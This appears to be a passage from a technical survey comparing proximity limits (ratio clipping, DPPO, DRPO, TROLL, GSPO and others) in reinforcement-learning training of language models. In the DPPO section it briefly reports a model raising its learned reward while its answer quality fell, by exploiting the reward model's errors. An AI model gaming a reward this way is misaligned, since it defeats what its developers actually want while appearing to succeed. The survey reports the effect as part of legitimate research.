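In one experiment, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion weights, was trained on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. Each batch was used for two updates. Setting the multiplier r to 1 while keeping the clipping barely affected stability over 300 steps, but keeping the multiplier and removing the clipping made training unstable. The multiplier was also unnecessary in three variants of GRPO.

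Dropping the correction introduces a bias proportional to r − 1, which is small after one or two updates, and removes the noise from very large ratios. Zhang and colleagues expect the correction to matter more as the number of updates grows. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion from theory, identifying limiting the update step as one of two principles for learning from off-policy data.

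Dr. GRPO was an exception. After 300 steps, its reward was 0.74 with clipping and 0.73 without. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its smaller updates, since it does not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation. The result comes from short runs on one task, but it fits the view that the need for a limit depends on how large the updates would otherwise be.

### One update per batch

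With one update per batch, GRPO improved at first but collapsed within 800 steps, as the policy moved far from the starting model. Off-policy data is therefore not the only danger, since each update in this setting uses data from the current policy. The ratio is always 1, so clipping never acts, as Engstrom and colleagues had noted. With two updates per batch, GRPO had stayed stable for 500 steps, or 1,000 updates. A shortage of data per update does not explain the difference, because the one-update run used 128 prompts per update, twice as many as the two-update runs.

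Reward crashed to zero around step 900 despite a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.001) for moving away from the starting model. Zhang and colleagues tried only this coefficient and acknowledge that a stronger penalty might delay or prevent the collapse. A stronger penalty did stabilise a different objective that used neither ratios nor clipping. In their second test, a mathematics model with 1.5 billion weights also degraded sharply late in training.

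### The likelihood gate

Zhang and colleagues looked for a limit that doesn't depend on the ratio. Suppose an update changes the probability p of one outcome by a small amount δ. The smallest possible KL divergence between the old and new distributions is then approximately

δ² / (2p(1 − p))

The formula holds because, for small changes, the KL divergence is half the sum of each outcome's squared change divided by its probability. If one outcome's probability p changes by δ, the others must change by −δ in total. The divergence is smallest when they share that change in proportion to their probabilities, which gives ½(δ²/p + δ²/(1 − p)), the same as the formula. Changing a probability of 0.5 by 0.001 therefore requires a divergence of at least 0.000002, while the same change at 0.99 requires at least 0.00005, about 25 times as much.

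Their method, *likelihood-gated policy optimization* (LGPO), therefore ignores answers the model is already very confident about. It averages the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens under the current policy and drops the answer from the update if the average exceeds −0.15, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.86. LGPO doesn't need probabilities from the old policy.

The formula alone is a weak argument for the gate, because it compares equal changes in probability, which a gradient step doesn't produce. In a softmax, raising an outcome's underlying score by u changes its probability by about p(1 − p)u, so the divergence is about p(1 − p)u²/2. This divergence is smallest when p is close to 0 or 1. Zhang and colleagues reply that confident tokens can still move, because Adam rescales small gradients.

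The experiments are more persuasive. With one update per batch, LGPO, which discards answers the model is confident in, stayed stable where GRPO collapsed. Discarding the same share of answers at random led to collapse within 100 steps, so the benefit did not come from using fewer samples. Keeping even a small fraction of the confident answers also caused collapse. Discarding only the correct confident answers did too, which means that confident wrong answers were part of the problem.

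The gate removed 24.7% of the training tokens on Countdown. About half of these had zero advantage, so they would have had no effect anyway, and only 6% came from answers with a positive advantage. The threshold still needs care, because a looser one led to early collapse and a tighter one made reward level off at a lower value before training became unstable.

LGPO's average accuracy on mathematics was 26.0% with the larger model and 34.0% with the smaller, similar to GRPO's 25.5% and 33.0%. One pass through about 7,500 training problems took 2.85 hours with LGPO and 3.37 with GRPO, about 15% less time, which Zhang and colleagues call an 18% speedup. LGPO is faster because it doesn't recompute the old policy's probabilities, so the gain would be smaller over a system that reuses the probabilities recorded when the answers were written. LGPO also stayed stable with 8 and 16 updates per batch.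 All the tests used models with 3 billion weights or fewer.

### Drift and oversized steps

A proximity constraint therefore serves two purposes. It keeps the policy from drifting too far from the data during repeated updates on the same batch, and it keeps any single step from going too far, even when the data are fresh. A fresh batch gives a gradient that points in the right direction on average, but the learning rate and optimizer determine how far the policy moves, and noise in the batch may make the policy worse.

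GRPO's way of assigning credit may make oversized steps more likely as training succeeds. When seven of eight answers are correct, the one wrong answer gets an advantage of −2.65, compared with −1 when half are wrong. By then the model is confident about most of its tokens, including the correct steps in the wrong answer, and the update sharply lowers the probability of every token in that answer. This would explain why the collapses with one update per batch came late, and why gating only the correct answers did not help.

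Some of the collapse on Countdown may have come from a numerical mismatch between the answer-writing and training programs, rather than from step size. Zhang and colleagues recomputed the old probabilities because the two programs gave different values, so their fresh data were slightly off-policy. In the VeXact experiments, training with one update per batch and no clipping stayed stable once the probabilities matched exactly. LGPO prevented the collapse without removing the mismatch, but the mismatch could still be a cause, since the gate might have removed the updates that it made dangerous. Repeating the Countdown runs with matching probabilities would show how much of the collapse comes from step size alone.

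Clipping can only reduce drift within a batch, while TRPO tests each trial step, so it can also catch an oversized step on fresh data.

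## Which limits let language models learn fast without collapsing?

Several recent limits let language models learn faster than ratio clipping, with fewer collapses. Most of them gain speed by letting unlikely tokens change by a larger factor in each batch. The limits that performed best in direct tests also measure the change from the policy that generated the answers. Nearly all the evidence comes from researchers who tested their own method against baselines they set up themselves, so the ranking of the methods is much less certain than the faults they found in clipping.

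### What a ratio limit slows

Ratio clipping limits unlikely tokens just as it limits unlikely actions in simulated control. If a token in a correct answer has a probability of 0.0001, clipping removes its gradient long before it can reach 0.01, a ratio of 100, although that rise would move only about 1% of the probability. But if updates lower a token in a wrong answer from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.81, which is inside the usual clipping range, so the token keeps its gradient although 19% of the probability has moved.

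The table shows, for each limit, how many batches a token needs to rise from a probability of 0.0001 to 0.5, and how far a token at 0.99 may fall in one batch before it loses its gradient. The KL row treats all tokens except the sampled one as a single outcome.

| Limit per batch | Batches from 0.0001 to 0.5 | Lowest point for a token at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 | 47 | 0.79 |
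| Ratio between 0.8 and 1.28 | 35 | 0.79 |
| Absolute change of at most 0.2 | 3 | 0.79 |
| Absolute change of at most 0.15 | 4 | 0.84 |
| KL divergence of at most 0.05 | 5 | 0.92 |

These figures are nominal, since real ratios drift outside the clipping range, but they show where the speed comes from. They also qualify Qi and colleagues' claim that clipping is too loose with confident tokens. A token whose ratio stays above 0.8 can't lose more than 0.2 in probability, so an absolute limit of 0.2 is no stricter for tokens whose probability is falling. A limit of 0.15 is stricter only for those that start above 0.75. The KL limit is clearly stricter for the most confident tokens.

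### How DPPO measures the change

Qi and colleagues' divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO) keeps PPO's structure but changes the test for dropping a token's gradient. DPPO drops the gradient only if the token's probability has already moved in the direction its advantage favours and the distribution at that position has moved by more than a threshold δ. A token whose probability has moved the wrong way always keeps its gradient, as in PPO.

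Measuring the whole distribution would mean storing more than 100,000 probabilities for every token of every answer, so DPPO uses one of two approximations. The binary version uses only the sampled token, measuring either the absolute change in its probability or the two-outcome KL divergence from the table. The other version tracks the 20 most likely tokens and groups the rest together. In one run, those 20 tokens held 99.4% of the probability at the start and 99.9% after 100 steps, so this version misses very little.

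Both approximations can underestimate the true distance but never overestimate it. Like the ratio, the binary one shows no change if the sampled token keeps its probability while two other tokens swap theirs. In a comparison on a model with 30 billion weights, the two approximations performed about equally well, so missing such changes seems to have done little harm there.

### The updates that caused the collapse

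To test stability, Qi and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve some of the time. A model trained with a stable method should eventually solve all of them. Each round of training used 64 problems, with eight answers to each, to make four updates.

Training collapsed with the plain surrogate, which has no limit, and with CISPO, which MiniMax introduced in 2025. CISPO never drops a token and only caps the ratio used as a multiplier. In both cases, the gap between the answer-writing program's probabilities and the training program's grew before reward fell. DPPO kept this gap small and reached nearly perfect reward, with a δ of 0.15 for absolute change or 0.05 for KL divergence. A limit was still needed even though the learning rates in this kind of training are tiny, around 10⁻⁶.

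A third method, MiniRL, collapsed even though it had a limit. It clips ratios measured against old probabilities that the training program has recomputed. To test whether this caused the collapse, Qi and colleagues took the stable KL version of DPPO and replaced the sampling program's probabilities with recomputed ones, changing nothing else. It collapsed too. As in the VeXact experiments, recomputing the old probabilities meant that the limit did not account for the disagreement between the two programs. The improvement bounds, by contrast, concern the distance from the policy that produced the data. Using the recorded probabilities also avoids the recomputation, which Qi and colleagues put at about 25% of training cost.

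They then looked for the smallest limit that would prevent collapse. Starting from the method with no limit, they blocked updates only for tokens that were in below-average answers and whose probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. This stabilised training. A threshold of 0.8 did not, and neither did a threshold of 0.5 measured from the recomputed probabilities. The blocked updates made up at most 0.5% of the total, and reward became more erratic when their share rose.

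Qi and colleagues suggest that punishing a token the model considers likely damages what it knows. This would fit the evidence from likelihood-gated training that confident wrong answers are dangerous, but they did not test the explanation directly. The experiment also provides little evidence on whether it is better to limit the ratio or the absolute change in probability. A token whose probability has fallen by 0.5 has a ratio of at most 0.5, so ordinary clipping at 0.8 would also have stopped penalizing it, provided the ratio was measured against the sampling policy.

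### Relaxing the limit for unlikely tokens

The argument for a different measure is that it lets the model learn faster. Qi and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and removed clipping for tokens whose probability under the old policy was below a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.1, the model learned substantially faster than when clipping applied to every token. In the fully clipped run, most of the clipped tokens had probabilities below about 0.15, and they tended to occur where the model spread its probability over several continuations.

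Removing only the upper limit for unlikely tokens kept the policy more random but made learning little faster. Removing only the lower limit, which let the probability of unlikely tokens in wrong answers fall freely, made learning much faster at first, but reward later dropped as the policy lost its randomness. Removing both limits made learning fast and stable.

They also listed the tokens that clipping stopped most often in a model with 4 billion weights. Many were digits, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait", "Thus" and "Since", which they take as a sign that clipping obstructs learning where reasoning happens. The lists are weak evidence for this because they rank tokens by raw counts, so any common token would appear in them, and they also contain "the", commas and spaces.

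### The larger DPPO runs

Qi and colleagues then trained five larger configurations on about 13,000 mathematics problems: a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights, the same model with *router replay*, a version already trained to reason, a version that trained only small add-on matrices, and an ordinary model with 8 billion weights. Router replay makes the training program use the same subnetworks as the answer-writing program, which removes much of the mismatch between the two programs.

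DPPO learned faster and finished higher than both baselines in all five. Without replay, CISPO failed completely on the 30-billion-parameter model, and GRPO with a range of 0.8 to 1.27 collapsed on the reasoning version. DPPO without replay beat the baselines with replay, and adding replay improved DPPO further. DPPO's results hardly changed for absolute limits from 0.10 to 0.20.

Most of these runs used an absolute limit of 0.2. For tokens whose probability is falling, that limit is no stricter than clipping, so DPPO's advantage over GRPO probably came from letting more tokens learn. The GRPO baseline may also have been weaker than necessary, because Qi and colleagues tried several upper edges for its range but kept the lower edge at 0.8, although their own experiment had found that the lower edge mattered more for speed.

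Learning faster is less useful when the reward is flawed. In a test with a learned reward model, DPPO raised a 4-billion-weight model's reward to 70.3 by step 450, against 45.2 for GRPO. But on AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate test of answer quality, later versions scored worse than earlier ones even as reward rose, because the model was exploiting the reward model's errors. Qi and colleagues therefore compared versions from step 150, when DPPO won 80.9% of comparisons and GRPO 77.1%, after adjusting for answer length. Before this training, the model won 59.4%.

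### A limit that pushes back

DPPO drops a token's gradient at the boundary, but does nothing to bring the token back. Yao and colleagues replaced the cut-off with a smooth weight in June 2026. Their method, divergence regularized policy optimization (DRPO), adapts Simple Policy Optimization, which adds a quadratic penalty on the ratio's distance from 1. DRPO multiplies that penalty by the token's old probability:

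r × A − (|A| / 2δ) × old probability × (r − 1)²

The extra factor turns a limit on the ratio into a limit on the absolute change, since old probability × (r − 1) is simply the new probability minus the old one. Each token's ordinary gradient then gets the weight

1 − (change in probability in the favoured direction) / δ

With δ = 0.2, a token that has not moved has a weight of 1. The weight falls to 0.5 after a move of 0.1 in the favoured direction and to zero after a move of 0.2. At 0.3 it is −0.5, so the gradient pulls the token back. A token that has moved 0.1 in the opposite direction has a weight of 1.5.

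DRPO and Simple Policy Optimization weight rare tokens very differently. If a token in a correct answer has risen in probability from 0.0001 to 0.01, Simple Policy Optimization with ε = 0.2 gives it a weight of −494, while DRPO gives it 0.95. Such rare tokens are not unusual, since 7.8% of the tokens sampled from the 30-billion-weight model had a probability of 0.01 or less.

Yao and colleagues compared five objectives in six settings, with models of 1.5 to 35 billion weights. Two of the settings used 8-bit arithmetic, which widens the gap between the two programs. DRPO matched or beat the best baseline in every setting. GRPO and Simple Policy Optimization were generally unstable and often collapsed early in 8-bit arithmetic. The objective with no limit did well in some settings but lost accuracy in three of the six, in the worst case from 0.25 to 0.17. A plain KL penalty did worse than DRPO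 in every setting. Yao and colleagues show that when this penalty is estimated from sampled tokens, its gradient depends on the ratio, so it has the same bias against rare tokens. A plain penalty also makes the boundary depend on the size of the advantage, which is why DRPO multiplies its penalty by |A|. Removing that factor made training unstable.

Yao and colleagues give a threshold of δ = 12.5 for DRPO. Since no probability can change by more than 1, their formula would keep the weight between 0.92 and 1.08, so it could never turn negative. Either the code scales the threshold differently from the formula, or something other than the pull-back produced the gains. In one of their experiments, applying the penalty only outside DPPO's boundary worked about as well as the full method, and they conclude that the correction there matters most. That conclusion is hard to rely on until the threshold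 is clear.

The comparison with DPPO also needs care, even though four of DRPO's six authors worked on DPPO. The main experiments all used DPPO's recommended threshold of 0.15. When Yao and colleagues tuned the threshold, 0.15 worked best for the 30-billion-parameter model in ordinary precision, but DPPO still trailed DRPO. In fully 8-bit training, DPPO with a threshold of 0.6 did about as well as DRPO. So DRPO's clearest advantage may be that one setting works across more training setups.

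### Projecting the policy back

Becker, Freymuth and colleagues (2025), in *TROLL*, enforce a KL limit at every token position instead of discouraging moves beyond it. If the new distribution at a position is within the limit, they leave it alone. Otherwise they replace it with the closest distribution inside the limit, which is a blend of the old and new distributions:

log projected = (η × log old + log new) / (η + 1), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1

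A short numerical search finds the η that puts the blend on the limit. Suppose the old policy gave two tokens 0.5 each, the new one gives them 0.9 and 0.1, and the limit is 0.05. The search finds η ≈ 2.4, and the blend gives the tokens about 0.66 and 0.34.

The training objective then computes its ratios from the projected probabilities. These are always exactly at the limit, so the reward's gradient can still change which tokens gain probability at that distance but can't increase the distance. An additional term pulls the network's own output towards the projection, since the network could otherwise drift without bound. To save memory, Becker and colleagues keep at most 64 tokens per position, and 5 to 10 usually cover 99.999% of the probability.

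They took five training methods that normally use clipping and replaced only the limit. The table shows the share of held-out mathematics problems that a model with 8 billion weights solved after training.

| Training method | With clipping | With TROLL's projection |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.640 | 0.691 |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.653 | 0.674 |
| PPO | 0.602 | 0.715 |
| GSPO | 0.000 | 0.706 |
| REINFORCE++ | 0.626 | 0.728 |

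On a separate set of harder tests, GRPO's gain shrank to one point (0.541 with clipping, 0.551 with the projection), and Dr. GRPO did slightly better with clipping. On programming tasks, the projection added 7 to 18 points. The two limits affected about the same number of tokens, so TROLL's advantage did not come from restraining more of them.

Becker and colleagues also tested tighter and looser limits. As in simulated control, a looser limit led to a lower final success rate, and a tighter one slowed learning. Unlike in simulated control, TROLL still reached the same final success rate with a tighter limit, at least within the tested range. The experiments cover ordinary models of up to 14 billion weights but no mixture-of-experts models, where the mismatch between programs is worst.

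### Methods that move or widen the ratio limit

*DAPO.* DAPO, an open-source training system from 2025, made the simplest change. It raises the upper edge of the clipping range from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower edge at 0.8, to give unlikely tokens more room to grow. The gain for any single token is small, since a token with probability 0.01 can now reach 0.0128 instead of 0.012. Other researchers have since found that the policy can become too random. In the larger DPPO experiments, GRPO with this kind of range had excessive entropy in all five configurations.

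Riemannian clipping, from *Beyond Euclidean Clipping* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026), sets the width of the clipping range according to the token's old probability p. For small updates, a token contributes about ½p(r − 1)² to the KL divergence, so allowing every token the same contribution gives a width of √(δ/p). With δ = 0.02, a token at 0.01 may rise to 0.024 in one batch, compared with 0.012 under ordinary clipping. A token at 0.8 may rise to 0.93, compared with 0.96. Trust-region-guided PPO similarly derived wider ranges for rare actions from a KL limit.

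Cai and colleagues trained four models on about 18,000 mathematics problems, with eight updates per batch, and tested them on seven competitions. The table shows average scores in percent.

| | 1.7 billion weights | 3 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 11.2 | 6.4 | 25.7 | 28.5 |
| DAPO | 12.4 | 7.4 | 27.1 | 30.6 |
| GSPO | 13.3 | 7.2 | 26.8 | 32.1 |
| Best of two other clipping variants | 14.8 | 7.4 | 28.4 | 35.3 |
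| Riemannian clipping | 15.4 | 8.6 | 30.1 | 38.5 |

On AIME 2024, an American school competition, the 8-billion-parameter model took 40 steps with Cai and colleagues' method to pass the score that GRPO reached in 200. They ran the baselines at their default settings, but tried seven settings of their own method and scored them on AIME 2024, which is also one of the seven tests. This favours their method but can't explain the whole gap, because every setting with a similar δ for the two edges scored between 40.8 and 43.8 on AIME 2024, against 31.7 for GRPO.

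With the default δ = 0.05, the method's range is wider than GRPO's for every token, including the most confident, although Cai and colleagues present it as loosening the limit for rare tokens and tightening it for common ones. When they made the upper edge much wider than the lower one, entropy exploded, reward dropped suddenly, and the score fell below 29. This result and the DPPO experiment on removing one edge at a time suggest that widening both edges is safer than widening only one.

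*GSPO.* Group sequence policy optimization, also from 2025, clips a single ratio for the whole answer, the geometric mean of its token ratios. The clipping range must be very narrow, typically a few thousandths. A mean ratio of 1.003 makes a 1,000-token answer 20 times as likely. At the usual width of 0.2, the answer could become 10⁷⁹ times as likely before clipping took effect.

A limit on the whole answer can miss a large change at one position. If one token's probability in a 1,000-token answer falls from 0.99 to 0.05 and the others don't change, the geometric mean of the token ratios is 0.997, right at the edge of a limit that lets it fall 0.003 below 1. Qi and colleagues identified falls like this as the cause of collapse.

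*Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets the upper edge of the clipping range according to how many answers in the group were correct. In a group of eight, the width is 0.005 if one answer is correct, 0.0041 if four are, and 0.003 if all eight are. The paper starts from the exact solution of the KL-penalised problem, in which answers with larger advantages move further. A fixed range stops them at the same point as the rest.

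On a model with 1.5 billion weights, this raised the AIME 2024 score to 17.9, from 16.2 for GSPO with a fixed range of 0.003 below and 0.005 above. Jia and colleagues repeated that comparison with three random seeds and found the gain statistically significant, but most of their other results come from a single run. The average over six tests rose only from 37.7 to 37.9, and the score on AMC, an easier competition, fell from 55.3 to 53.4. They expected this pattern, because correct answers are rare only on hard problems. Another experiment supports the mechanism. They switched a GSPO run to the adaptive range at step 600, when clipping had begun to have a noticeable effect, and its scores then stayed higher than those of the run that continued unchanged.

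*Advantage clipping.* Huang, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Towards Better Training Signal*, limit the product r × A, which determines how strongly each token changes the network. A token whose product falls outside a fixed interval contributes no gradient. Unlike PPO's clipping, this also limits tokens in wrong answers whose ratios have become very large. In eight comparisons on models of up to 8 billion weights, the method scored 1.6 to 4.0 points higher than PPO and 0.6 to 1.5 higher than GRPO. It reached PPO's best score in about a sixth of the steps. These figures use each run's best score at any point, so they don't show whether a run later got worse.

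### Many updates first, the limit afterwards

In *Extreme Region Policy Distillation*, Chen, Wang and Yan (2026) tested how much a batch could improve a model if training continued beyond a few updates. They generated answers to about 1,000 prompts once and repeatedly updated two small reasoning models on them. Both models needed dozens of updates to get the full benefit, and one was worse after six updates than at the start. After those dozens of updates, performance levelled off while the policy kept drifting and its entropy changed sharply. Tightening the KL limit didn't fix this and only lowered the model's best performance.

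They therefore split the work into two stages. The first stage trains a *teacher* on the batch with only a weak limit. The second stage returns to the old policy and trains it on the same answers with a clipped objective, using a new advantage for each token:

log (teacher's probability / old policy's probability)

After rescaling, a token that the teacher made twice as likely gets a positive advantage, and one that it made half as likely gets a negative one. This signal is much more detailed than GRPO's, which gives every token in an answer the same credit. Chen and colleagues report that the resulting policy performs as well as the teacher or better, with a much smaller KL divergence from the old policy, so much of the teacher's movement was unnecessary. The second stage adds computation but needs no new answers, which usually take the most computation to generate.

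### Does capping the ratio help?

Truncating importance weights caps the multiplier r at a ceiling, such as 3, to stop a few tokens with enormous ratios from dominating an update. In the 1,460-problem test, Qi and colleagues found that both the method with no limit and MiniRL collapsed sooner with a ceiling of 3 than without one. They suspect truncation introduces the same bias as clipping, since rare tokens have the most extreme ratios and so lose the most signal.

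Other evidence conflicts with this. GRPO stayed stable without a multiplier in Zhang and colleagues' runs. A ceiling would also limit the very large ratios that led to the collapses Miao and colleagues saw, and the larger DPPO runs themselves used a ceiling of 5.

The two sides tested different things. Qi and colleagues tested the ceiling only on methods that collapsed with or without it, because those methods had no other limit or measured it from the wrong policy. Zhang and colleagues kept a working limit and made two updates per batch. A ceiling may therefore be harmless, or even useful, when another limit already controls the policy, but CISPO's collapses suggest that it may fail as a substitute for one. Runs that kept DPPO's mask and varied only the ceiling would help settle this.

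### Disagreements over hard problems and baselines

Papers on group-adaptive clipping and advantage clipping both report gains, but the two methods treat rare correct answers on hard problems in nearly opposite ways. Group-adaptive clipping allows the largest updates for these answers. Huang and colleagues, who use advantage clipping, observed that hard prompts produce a tail of very large positive advantages and easy prompts a tail of very large negative ones. They remove both tails because they believe that problems of medium difficulty give the best signal.

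The difference may come partly from how each method scales its advantages. Jia and colleagues skip GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so when one answer in eight is correct, its advantage is only a third as large as in standard GRPO. The larger advantages may need a tighter limit on each update than the smaller ones. Neither paper compares its limit with the other's, so this explanation remains a guess.

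GSPO's results as a baseline depend heavily on who runs it. It beat GRPO on all four models in the Riemannian clipping experiments, and Jia and colleagues found it the strongest of the methods without an adaptive limit. When Becker and colleagues ran it with clipping, it solved none of the held-out problems with one model and 9% with another, but with their projection it solved 71% and 39%. Their result shows that the projection can succeed where clipping fails, but GSPO would also diverge with a clipping range suited to token ratios, because that range barely limits a whole-answer ratio.
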